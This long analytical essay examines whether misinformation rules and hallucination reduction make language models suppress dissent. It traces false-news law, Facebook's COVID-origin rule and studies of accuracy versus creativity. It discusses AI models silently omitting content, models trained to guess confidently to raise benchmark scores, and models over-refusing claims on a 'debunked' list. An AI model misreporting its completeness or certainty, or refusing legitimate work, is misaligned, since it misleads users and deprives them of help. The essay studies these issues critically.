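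An unexplained partial answer gives a user more information than a refusal, but the user may never learn that something was left out. Suppose a student asks how a cult managed to produce a nerve agent, and the model leaves out both the chemistry and the police mistakes that let the cult continue. If the model had refused, she would have gone to a library. Because the overview seems complete, she may write her essay without the police mistakes. The partial answer then serves her worse than a refusal would have, and it suppresses the same material less visibly.

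Pointing out a gap might sometimes help attackers, as developers could argue, but a would-be bomb-maker who reads "I've left out the quantities" learns nothing that he wouldn't notice when he tried to follow the instructions. Silence can also be dangerous, because someone who thinks she has complete instructions for handling a chemical may go ahead without the step that the model left out.

OpenAI's method allows a model to omit content with or without saying so. Its helpfulness score rewards transparent refusals, but the formula has no separate penalty for undisclosed omissions, and a vague answer could score well if the grader rates it as helpful. Anthropic's rule against giving a weaker answer without disclosing it is clearer, though the rule doesn't guarantee that Claude follows it.

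Falling refusal rates are hard to interpret because a developer can lower its rate either by giving more full answers or by replacing refusals with vague answers.

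## How "misinformation" became a reason to remove speech

The Future of Free Speech blamed the refusals in its 2024 study on companies' vague rules about hate speech and misinformation. Critics of the misinformation rules often argue that social media companies removed claims that later became open questions, and that language models following similar rules will also suppress reasonable opinions. Whether they are right depends partly on what "misinformation" means, and its meaning has widened a great deal.

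### Two words with separate histories

For most of its history, "misinformation" just meant wrong information. Merriam-Webster's *Misinformation* dates the word's first known use to 1605, while A Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue's *Misinformatio(u)n* (1971) traces it in English to 1587. The Scottish dictionary quotes a 1623 letter whose writer feared that misinformation about his side's proceedings would reach the king. People who use the word now usually worry about what the public believes.

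"Disinformation" comes from Soviet military and intelligence work. According to Merriam-Webster's *disinformation*, the Russian verb was in use by 1925, and a Soviet encyclopedia of the 1930s defined the noun as information known to be false and secretly passed to an enemy. The word appeared in English in 1939, in a magazine article published under the name of Walter Krivitsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who had defected. Merriam-Webster found no good evidence for the popular story that Stalin invented the word and made it sound French to blame the West.

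The words "misinformation" and "disinformation" distinguish someone who is wrong from someone who lies. A woman who misreads a bus timetable and gives a friend the wrong time spreads misinformation, while a spy who plants a forged timetable spreads disinformation. The distinction is harder to apply on a social network, where thousands of people may share a liar's post because they believe it.

### Laws against false news

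Governments punished false reports long before the word "misinformation" was common. In 1275 an English statute made it an offence to spread "false News or Tales" that could cause discord between the king and his people or the great men of the realm. England repealed the long-obsolete offence in 1887. According to the history in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Zundel* (1992), Canada added it to its criminal code in 1892, perhaps because nobody there had noticed the repeal.

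The Canadian version of the law allowed up to two years in prison for publishing a statement that the publisher knew was false and that was likely to harm "a public interest". A jury convicted Ernst Zundel under it for publishing a pamphlet that claimed the Holocaust was a myth. The Supreme Court struck the law down by four votes to three.

The majority conceded that falsity might be easy to establish in Zundel's case, but they were troubled by how the trial had worked. The trial judge told the jury that no reasonable person could dispute the Nazis' mass murder of Jews, and that it could infer from this that Zundel knew his claims were false. Justice McLachlin wrote that when the public has settled views on a subject, a jury will reason that everyone knows a contrary claim is false, so the defendant must have known it too. She also feared what else the law might cover. In 1907 a court had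 used it to convict a man for publishing the words "Americans not wanted in Canada".

McLachlin added that even a deliberate falsehood can have some value, such as a doctor exaggerating an epidemic to persuade people to get inoculated. Under most modern definitions, that doctor would be spreading disinformation. The three dissenting judges replied that courts decide every day what is true, and that the law applied only to deliberate lies likely to cause serious harm.

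Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely said he had received the Medal of Honor, which was then a federal crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices found the law unconstitutional. Four of them wrote that a statement doesn't lose its constitutional protection merely by being false. If it did, they warned, the government could compile "a list of subjects about which false statements are punishable". The other two thought a narrower law might be acceptable, and Congress passed one in 2013 that covers lies told to obtain money or other benefits, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*.

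Even the dissent gives little support to a general ban on falsehood. Justice Alito would have upheld the law because he thought lies about medals were worthless. But he wrote that it would be "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" about history, the social sciences and other matters of public concern. He thought this was so even when scholars widely agree, because accepted wisdom sometimes turns out to be wrong.

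Neither ruling binds a company that removes posts or trains a model. Both laws applied only to people who knew they were saying something false, and prosecutors had to prove that they knew. During the pandemic, however, Facebook removed posts that made claims on its list, whether or not the people posting them believed the claims. Losing a post is a far smaller penalty than prison, so a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs. But a company can also make the mistake McLachlin worried about far more often than a court, because it handles millions of posts and holds no trials.

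### From memory experiments to social media

Researchers gave "misinformation" a more technical meaning. *False memories to fake news* (2026) reports that in the 1950s the word was relatively uncommon in academic writing and appeared almost entirely in medicine and public health, in titles such as *Combating Food Misinformation and Quackery*. Psychologists later adopted it for research on memory. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". In later experiments, psychologists gave witnesses false details and counted how many witnesses remembered them as real.

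*False memories to fake news* argues that research on misinformation since 2016 owes more to this tradition than people generally acknowledge. If so, that research took the word "misinformation" from psychologists who could much more easily tell what was false. A psychologist who has made the film knows whether there was broken glass on the road, so she can be certain when a suggestion about it is false. Researchers who study posts about a new virus have no comparable record to check them against.

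Research on misinformation grew quickly after the 2016 US presidential election. In Penn Today's *How unflagged, factual content drives vaccine hesitancy* (2024), the computational social scientist Duncan Watts refers to "many thousands of papers" on the dangers of false information on social media. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan supplied much of the vocabulary in a 2017 report, which the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* summarises. They defined misinformation as false information shared without intent to harm, and disinformation as false information shared by someone who knows it is false and wants to cause harm. Their third term, "mal-information", means genuine information shared to cause harm, such as a private letter leaked to humiliate its writer.

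Wardle and Derakhshan define misinformation as false, but *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) presents their definition alongside a list of types that includes genuine content in a false context and the misleading use of information to frame an issue. Later definitions count such material as misinformation. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), academics now broadly accept that "misinformation" means information that the best public evidence of the time shows to be false or misleading, spread by people who don't know this. In *Definitions*, a chapter of an open textbook, Gibbs cites a still wider account by the information scholar Nicole Cooke, in which misinformation may be merely incomplete, uncertain or ambiguous.

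Consider a newspaper's accurate report that a healthy doctor died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Whether it is misinformation depends on the definition:

| Source | Meaning of "misinformation" | Includes the report? |
|---|---|---|
| A Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue | Erroneous or incorrect information | No |
| Council of Europe | False information shared without meaning harm | No |
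| *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* | Information that the best evidence of the time shows to be false or misleading | Yes, if it is misleading |
| Gibbs, citing Cooke | Incorrect, incomplete, uncertain or ambiguous information | Probably |

Cooke's definition of misinformation may be useful to a librarian who wants readers to notice a source's limits, and she says misinformation can retain some value. The definition would be an absurd basis for removing posts, because it would cover nearly everything scientists said about the coronavirus in early 2020, when their knowledge was incomplete and uncertain.

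*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* defines misinformation more carefully, by referring to the evidence of the time. This allows a claim to stop being misinformation when the evidence changes, even if no fact about the world has changed. Because the definition uses the word "shows", a claim that lacks good evidence counts as misinformation only if there is also good evidence against it.

### True stories that mislead

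Researchers had a good reason to look beyond plain falsehoods. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. They tested vaccine content in experiments with 18,725 people, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effect of the links they hadn't tested. They weighted each link's effect by how often people had seen it.

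A link that fact-checkers had flagged as false was more likely to put a reader off vaccination than an unflagged sceptical link, but few people saw the flagged ones. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user overall, while unflagged sceptical links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

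So if Facebook had hidden the flagged links from everyone, it would have prevented about 2 percent of the estimated loss (0.05 of 2.33 points). To prevent much of the rest, it would have had to restrict stories like the *Chicago Tribune*'s report about the doctor. The doctor had in fact died, and the report misled readers only if they concluded that such deaths were common or that the vaccine had certainly caused this one.

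The figures measure what people said they intended to do, not whether they got vaccinated. Some of the unflagged links may also have contained falsehoods, since fact-checkers can't examine every post. Still, the difference is too large for a few missed falsehoods to explain, and the article about the doctor shows that accurate reporting can have a large effect.

The study is good evidence that true stories can mislead people, but poor evidence that anyone should remove them. Doctors and journalists ought to report a patient's death after vaccination, because such reports are how people discover rare side effects. A newspaper could reduce the harm by adding how many people had received the vaccine safely. A language model can do this more easily, because it can include that number whenever someone asks about the death.

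### Facebook and the man-made virus

Critics most often cite Facebook's removal of claims that COVID-19 was man-made. Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed only false claims that could lead to imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. Independent fact-checkers rated other claims, and Facebook labelled the false ones and showed them to fewer people. Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice president for integrity, set out this policy in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* and added to it as the rules changed.

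On 8 February 2021, Facebook expanded the list of claims it would remove as "debunked". The additions included the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured", and claims that vaccines don't work, that catching the disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that vaccines are toxic or cause autism. The company said it had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies. It warned that it might remove whole pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared these claims.

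The next day, a WHO-led team visiting Wuhan called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". This seemed to support Facebook's position, but experts were less united than the statement suggested. When the team published its report at the end of March, the WHO's director-general said that every hypothesis remained open and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation. In May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that accidental release from a laboratory and natural spread from animals were both still viable explanations.

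On 26 May, President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the origin again. Facebook dropped the rule the same day, after 107 days. It cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and consultations with health experts (quoted in Fortune, 2021). Twitter left its policy on misleading COVID-19 information unchanged, Global News reported at the time.

None of these events showed that the virus was man-made. Biden said that the agencies that favoured one explanation were split between an animal source and a laboratory accident, with low or moderate confidence. In August the agencies reported that they were still split, but they agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and most of them thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. In 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory-related origin with low confidence, while the WHO's advisory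 group on origins found that the available evidence pointed towards an animal source but didn't rule out a laboratory.

Facebook's rule also didn't literally cover the theory that most scientists wanted to investigate. The rule was about a man-made or manufactured virus, and the theory was that a natural bat virus had escaped from a laboratory that had collected it. An expert would notice the difference, but a moderator with a few seconds for each post might miss it, as might someone deciding whether it was safe to post about Wuhan's laboratories at all. Many later accounts treat the two claims as one, which makes Facebook's rule look broader than it was and its reversal look like proof of a laboratory leak.

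Facebook was wrong to say that the claim that the virus was deliberately engineered had been debunked. Virologists had presented some evidence against it from the virus's genome in 2020, but this left real doubt. A label such as "most experts think this is unlikely" would have been accurate in February 2021 and still defensible in May. Removing posts gave Facebook no way to distinguish an unlikely claim from a refuted one.

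Nobody outside Facebook knows how many posts it removed under this rule. KSL reported more than 16 million removals under the company's rules on COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation, but didn't say how many concerned the origin of the virus. According to Rosen, Facebook also labelled about 50 million posts in April 2020 on the basis of about 7,500 fact-checking articles, or roughly 6,700 posts per article. Software found copies of fact-checked posts, so one fact-checker's mistake could affect thousands of them.

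### Whether anyone can apply the label reliably

Several scholars think the problem is wider than one bad decision. In *The Importance of Epistemology for the Study of Misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) complain that researchers who study false beliefs rarely explain how they decided the beliefs were false. Researchers who rely on fact-checkers or official bodies adopt those sources' standards, along with any mistakes.

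Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023), in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, argue that many researchers and journalists exaggerate the problem. Narrowly defined, false news makes up a small part of what most people see online, and the people who consume much of it usually already agreed with it. In his 2024 essay *Misinformation Researchers Are Wrong*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that if misinformation means clear falsehoods, it is fairly rare and probably has less influence than people fear. If it also includes every true statement that might mislead, it is everywhere, including in good newspapers and scientific journals, and nobody can identify it without relying on their own view of what matters.

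The psychologist Ullrich Ecker defends the concept of misinformation. In *Misinformation Poses a Bigger Threat to Democracy Than You Might Think* (2024), he and his colleagues point to facts that evidence has established beyond reasonable doubt, such as that the Holocaust happened and that COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives. Denials of these facts are easy to identify as misinformation, even if other claims are harder to judge. In another article that year, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker and colleagues argue that misinformation is common enough to matter on a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it affects what people believe and do.

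Ecker and colleagues are right about the easy cases. A fact-checker can reject the claim that vaccines contain microchips without a philosophy of truth. But their argument about certainty works best for plain falsehoods, while their claim about how common misinformation is depends partly on counting misleading material, which is much harder to be certain about. The Facebook figures fit Williams's dilemma well, since the flagged links had little total effect and the sceptical links with a large effect included accurate news.

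Williams goes too far if he means nobody can ever judge whether a true statement misleads. An advertisement is plainly misleading if it cites "nine out of ten dentists" without mentioning that the company asked only ten, and courts decide such cases under consumer law. They can do so because the question is narrow, the advertiser can defend itself, and the judge must give reasons. Output filters and moderators working through a queue of posts have none of these advantages.

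Fact-checkers can be reliable in the sense that they give a claim the same rating, and still all be wrong. In February 2021, most moderators who followed Facebook's list would have agreed about a post saying that the virus was man-made. Because they were all using the same list, their agreement would not have been evidence about whether the claim was true.

### How the word became partisan

In April 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which it said would coordinate the department's existing work and have no power to police speech. Opponents called it a Ministry of Truth, after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that four justices had mentioned when they ruled for Alvarez. The department suspended the board after about three weeks and closed it in August. The board had censored nobody, but the department had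 given it an ominous name and explained its job badly, and many Americans came to associate the word "disinformation" with government control.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with notes written by users, which appear under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. This system avoids giving a few organisations the power to decide what is false, but it may work slowly on divisive subjects, where people who usually disagree are unlikely to agree about a note.

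Six months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use the framework voluntarily to assess the dangers of their systems. Removing that word, "misinformation", wouldn't stop developers from filtering false claims, and they would still need a way to decide whether their models gave dangerous medical advice.

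Officials will still have to judge accuracy to enforce the FTC's proposed policy on secretly steered models. People who distrust government judgments about misinformation have the same reason to distrust government judgments about "truth-seeking" models. The Supreme Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* without ruling on coercion, so the courts did not settle how far officials had pushed platforms to remove posts.

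### The argument from old mistakes

Critics of language models can now state their argument from history:

1. Companies have applied the label "misinformation" to claims that later became open questions.
2. The rules for language models use the same label.
3. Therefore language models will suppress legitimate dissent.

Facebook's ban on the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made shows that such mistakes happen, but one case can't show how often. Critics choose the cases in which a company had to retreat, and few people remember the removal of a post recommending bleach. Of the four banned claims that Rosen listed as examples in February 2021, Facebook stopped removing one within four months. The other three were false as general statements and still are. One in four would be an alarming error rate, but Facebook picked these examples to illustrate a longer list, so they aren't a reliable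 basis for estimating the error rate of the whole list.

A researcher could measure how often Facebook was wrong to list a claim as debunked by asking specialists with different views to judge every listed claim, first by the evidence available at the time and then by the evidence available now. The study would have to count claims and posts separately, because one mistaken entry might account for a large share of the removals. It would also have to examine how broadly moderators read each entry. For example, it is false that catching COVID-19 is generally safer than being vaccinated, but a moderator applying the rule against that claim might also remove a doctor's reasonable question about the balance of risks for a particular age group.

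Removing listed claims could do more harm than good even if the error rate is low. Suppose 98 of 100 listed claims are false and two are open questions. If those two concern the origin of a pandemic and the safety of a common drug, suppressing them could do more damage than removing the other 98 prevents. There may also be more mistakes than the known ones, since people are less likely to re-examine a claim they seldom see. But critics can't assume there are many undiscovered mistakes, because that would make their argument impossible to test.

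A company runs little risk of error when it rejects a claim that scientists have tested for decades, such as a link between vaccines and autism, but a much greater risk when it rejects a claim about a disease that is a year old. The history therefore supports a narrower warning about new subjects, where the evidence is thin and experts are under pressure to sound certain.

The comparison between posts and model answers is imperfect. Facebook could leave up a post about the virus's origin without commenting, but a model asked about the origin has to respond, even if only to refuse. It can also explain that most virologists doubted the claim and why some scientists still wanted an investigation, which Facebook's rule didn't allow. If the model describes the dispute fairly, it suppresses nothing by declining to present the claim as fact. Refusing to help a user write her own article about the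 claim is much closer to removing a post.

A rule against a claim is harder to reverse in a language model than on a social network. Facebook changed its rule in a day, but a developer that has trained a model to treat a claim as debunked has to retrain the model. A model trained in February 2021 could have kept refusing to discuss the claim long after Facebook allowed it again.

The evidence about current models only partly supports the critics. In The Future of Free Speech's 2025 test, the models answered most of the contested prompts even though their companies' rules were still vague, so a broad rule makes suppression possible but not certain. For a more direct test, researchers could ask a model whose training ended in early 2021 about claims that experts later took more seriously, and compare those answers with its answers about claims that are still considered false.

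### Rules against misinformation and rules about evidence

Some developers' usage policies prohibit customers from using a model to spread false or misleading information. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars misleading claims about elections or harmful health practices if the aim is to deceive. Meta's policy for its Llama models bars creating or promoting disinformation. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, forbids spreading misinformation, which covers deceptive or misleading information as well as false information.

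Other rules describe how the model itself should answer. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and to speak plainly when the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to express uncertainty when it matters to the user and to present significant viewpoints fairly when people disagree. These rules require the model to judge the evidence each time instead of relying on a list of false claims. It may judge badly, but it can call a claim unlikely without refusing to discuss it.

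The differences are easiest to see if a chatbot had existed in February 2021 and its developer had chosen one of three rules. The likely results would be:

| Request | Refuse claims on a "debunked" list | Refuse to help deceive people | State the evidence and the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the virus come from? | Rules out a man-made virus | Answers | Answers, and says how strong the evidence is |
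| An essay arguing that the virus was man-made | Refuses | Writes it if the user seems sincere | Writes it, perhaps with a note on its weak points |
| A forged laboratory memo "proving" it | Refuses | Refuses | Gives no clear guidance |

The list gives the worst results for the question and the essay. It would have made the chatbot state more than anyone knew, and it would have stopped a user from making an argument that the company itself allowed on its network by the end of May. The rule about evidence handles both well but does little about the forged memo, because a forgery misrepresents its source whether or not its claims about the virus are true. A developer therefore also needs a rule against deception. Google's phrase about the aim to deceive suits that rule better than the word "misinformation", which by most definitions also covers sincere mistakes.

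A rule against deception is hard to apply because a model can't tell what a user intends. Someone who asks for an essay may believe its argument, be practising for a debate, or plan to publish it under a false name. But the model can detect some forms of deception from the request itself, such as forged documents, invented quotations and fake eyewitnesses, and refusing those hinders honest users very little.

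The rule about evidence can also lead a model to express too much doubt. If a developer rewards its model for sounding uncertain, the model may add the same cautious sentence to every answer. It would then say that experts disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and about whether vaccines cause autism. Only the first claim is true, and a parent who believed the second might leave a child unvaccinated.

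## Whether reducing hallucinations removes unorthodox ideas

Developers also train models to make fewer false statements, including on subjects that misinformation rules don't mention. *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) accepts that products for the public need to limit misinformation, but argues that "relentless optimization of factual adherence" weakens a model's ability to combine ideas in unfamiliar ways. If so, a model that learns to stop making things up might also stop suggesting ideas that most experts reject, a few of which turn out to be right.

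### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a chatbot had existed in 1984, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, had found bacteria in nearly all the ulcer patients they examined and suspected that the bacteria caused the ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005, but in 1984 few specialists believed them.

If a user asks this chatbot about ulcers, it might cite a Swedish trial of antibiotics that never took place. It might instead report Marshall and Warren's minority hypothesis and add that most specialists disagree. It might speculate that the same bacteria also cause stomach cancer, while admitting that it knows of no evidence. Or, if the user wants a story, it might write one about a village doctor who cures ulcers with mould.

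Only the invented citation is a hallucination, because it presents something false or unsupported as fact. The hypothesis has some evidence behind it, and its standing is described accurately. The speculation has no evidence but is labeled as such. The story is untrue, but the user asked for fiction. Training a model not to invent the Swedish trial doesn't count against the idea that the trial would have supported. Antibiotics do cure ulcers caused by bacteria, even though the trial never took place.

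The borders are less clear when a program judges the answers. Many automated graders compare an answer with a reference text. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as any part of an answer that the supplied text doesn't support. This suits a summary, which shouldn't add anything. But if a model summarises an article about ulcers and correctly adds that Marshall is Australian, by this definition the grader should flag the true statement because the article didn't mention it.

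Other graders use an answer key. In 1984, the key to a medical exam would probably have given acid as the main cause of ulcers, so a model that answered "bacteria" would have been marked wrong only for disagreeing with most doctors.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors that later training fails to remove. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

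A base model learns to imitate its training text, in which a date usually follows the words "was born on". If the text never gave Kalai's birthday, the model has no pattern to work it out from, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors arise even if the training text contains no mistakes. They show that a base model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

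"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often a base model will get isolated facts, such as birthdays, wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses facts that appear once because, when there are many of them, many others probably don't appear at all.

A base model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it would imitate its training text badly. Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that it often teaches guessing instead, because developers want high scores on popular tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits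 when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes the related complaint that most evaluations treat a confidently wrong model the same as one that was wrong but expressed appropriate doubt.

### A hypothesis held at 20 percent

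Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75 percent, the cost is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (They print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is above zero only when *p* is above 75 percent.

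| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In 1984 a well-informed model might have given a 20 percent chance to Marshall and Warren's theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Under the old scoring, it would have gained by asserting the theory if it had no better guess. Under the new scoring, it would have lost 2.2 points on average, so it should not have asserted the theory. But if it had answered only "I don't know", the user would not have learned from it that the theory existed.

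The model could instead answer that a few researchers suspect bacteria and that the chance they are right is about one in five. That answer is accurate even if the theory turns out to be false. The scoring rule has only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories leave out hedged answers and degrees of uncertainty.

The hypothesis will survive only if the grader judges the whole sentence, including "suspect" and "one in five", and not just the theory it mentions. The developer also has to reward useful hypotheses, because otherwise "I don't know" will always be at least as safe. The confidence threshold should depend on the task. The proposal includes the threshold in the question, so a doctor choosing a treatment could ask for 90 percent confidence, while a researcher looking for ideas could set it to zero and get the model's best guess.

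Another method is to score the probability that the model states, as meteorologists do with forecasts of rain. Under one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false. For theories that prove true one time in five, a model that always states 20 percent loses 0.16 points on average. It loses 0.20 if it dismisses them all and 0.80 if it asserts them all, so it does best by stating how likely each theory is to be true. But scoring requires knowing which theories are true, which took years to establish in the case of ulcers.

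### A proof that new statements bring errors

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, provide the best mathematical support for the charge. They say a model "innovates" if it has any chance of writing a statement that wasn't in its training text. They prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly also have some chance of hallucinating, or writing a false statement. If there are at most *K* facts and *U* possible statements that the model hasn't seen, the probability of this is at least 1 − *K*/*U*. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, it is at least 99.9 percent.

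The proof relies on an unusual definition of a fact. A statement is a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any true sentence that Wikipedia lacks is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also assume that the model cannot tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true, but real models often can. A model may be able to work out 48,213 + 7,779 without having seen that sum, and one trained on the evidence from Marshall and Warren's patients has a basis for rating bacteria a more likely cause of ulcers than moonlight.

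Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it. After training on 2,350 customer reviews, the programs that produced new sentences most often also produced the most sentences that judges didn't accept as reviews. Programs this simple can't check whether a new sentence makes sense. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback about what a model's answers mean may reduce hallucinations without stopping the model from innovating.

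### Experiments on accuracy and creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucinations to make models less creative. They tried three methods that work while a model is running, on five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families:

- **Chain of Verification:** the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
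- **DoLa:** software compares the predictions of an early and a late layer of the model, and favours words that become more likely in the late one.
- **Retrieval:** the model gets relevant documents to read before it answers.

One test used 199 programming problems and banned more and more of the usual techniques. Its score for divergent creativity was the share of techniques in a model's solution that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions. The other test asked three of the models for stories that met up to 39 requirements, and measured how varied the wording was. The approximate changes in divergent creativity were:

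| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Chain of Verification usually increased variety, DoLa usually reduced it, and retrieval had no consistent effect. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much, or how well the models solved the problem within the rules. So a model can check its work without becoming less inventive, though some ways of making it more factual do make it slightly less so. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa suppresses early layers that help produce unusual answers. When they strengthened the layers most closely linked to creativity, divergent scores rose without lowering convergent ones.

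The creativity scores have little to do with dissent. A program can earn a high divergent score by using a strange technique that doesn't work, and a story can have varied wording but a conventional plot. The experiment also didn't involve training, which is how developers would make a lasting change.

Yu and colleagues did train models, and found a much larger cost. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with different rewards:

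| Reward used in training | Summaries with hallucinations | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.34% | 16.95% |
| Avoiding hallucinations only | 0.72% | 9.74% |
| Good writing only | 24.31% | 43.35% |
| Average of both | 3.73% | 28.83% |
| Good writing, but only in answers judged free of hallucinations | 1.08% | 27.54% |

Training the model only to avoid hallucinations cut its writing score by more than two-fifths and shortened its answers. This supports the critics in cases where a developer rewards only accuracy. But the final version hallucinated much less than the original and wrote better. It was also trained mostly on creative writing at first and moved gradually to factual tasks, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the grader that supplied the rewards also measured the hallucinations, which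 may make the results look better than they are.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found a smaller downside with another training method. Six of seven models stayed as helpful or became more so, while Qwen3-8B, whose hallucinations fell the most, became slightly less helpful. This shows that models can become more accurate without becoming evasive, but not whether they still produce unorthodox ideas, since a helpful answer needn't be original.

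*CREATE* (2026) tests how well models connect ideas through chains of relations, and reports a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Scores for creative usefulness fell as the researchers required more of the relations in each chain to be correct. This drop is almost inevitable, because a stricter filter discards more chains. It doesn't show that training a model to be accurate would stop it from finding good chains. Under the strictest filter, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while the open-weight models' scores fell sharply.

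### Imagination and unsupported invention

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and scored each answer on both imagination, meaning novelty that the prompt allowed, and hallucination, meaning unsupported invention. For example, a clever repair using only the tools listed in the prompt counted as imagination, while a made-up software command counted as hallucination.

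Of 189 possible correlations between types of imagination and types of hallucination, 23 passed the researchers' statistical tests, and 22 of those were negative. For instance, models that drew better analogies were less likely to transfer facts wrongly from one subject to another.

Tang and colleagues call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Some versions of their imagination score gave less credit to unsupported answers, so the scoring itself produced part of the negative correlation, though six of the 22 correlations came from a version without this adjustment. The overall correlation was −0.41 with automated scores but only −0.14 with human ratings. Comparing different models also can't show what happens to one model when its developer trains it to be more accurate. Still, if imagination depended on a tendency to make things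 up, the most imaginative models should have hallucinated more, and they didn't.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, defend hallucinations on different grounds, arguing that people also use stories to make sense of incomplete information. They prefer the word "confabulation", which psychiatrists use when a patient fills gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. They trained a program to rate how much a text resembles a story, from 0 to 1, and applied it to three collections of dialogue. Hallucinated answers scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three (0.62 against 0.52, 0.66 against 0.56, and 0.66 against 0.64). More story-like answers were also slightly more coherent.

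These differences are weak evidence that hallucinations are valuable. People wrote the answers in the first collection, so that result isn't about language models. The truthful answers there also included generic and uncooperative replies, which read less like stories. The link with coherence was statistically clear but explained very little of the variation between answers.

Sui and colleagues are right that the ability to tell stories is worth keeping, but a model can use it when someone asks for a story. A patient who asks about her medication gains nothing from a coherent story. Tang and colleagues also looked for types of hallucination that people find acceptable. Their human raters accepted about a fifth of unsupported content, with little difference between types.

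### Proteins designed by "hallucination"

Sui and colleagues also mention the discovery of new proteins as a use for hallucinations. Biologists do call one method of designing proteins "hallucination." According to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, the method dates from 2020 and was inspired by Google's DeepDream, a program that turns photographs into dreamlike images.

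*De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* describes one version. To design new enzymes that produce light, the researchers began with the sequences of 2,000 natural proteins. At each step, a program changed a sequence, and a neural network predicted the new protein's shape. The program used the network's confidence in its prediction, and how closely the predicted shape matched the desired structure, to guide the search for better designs.

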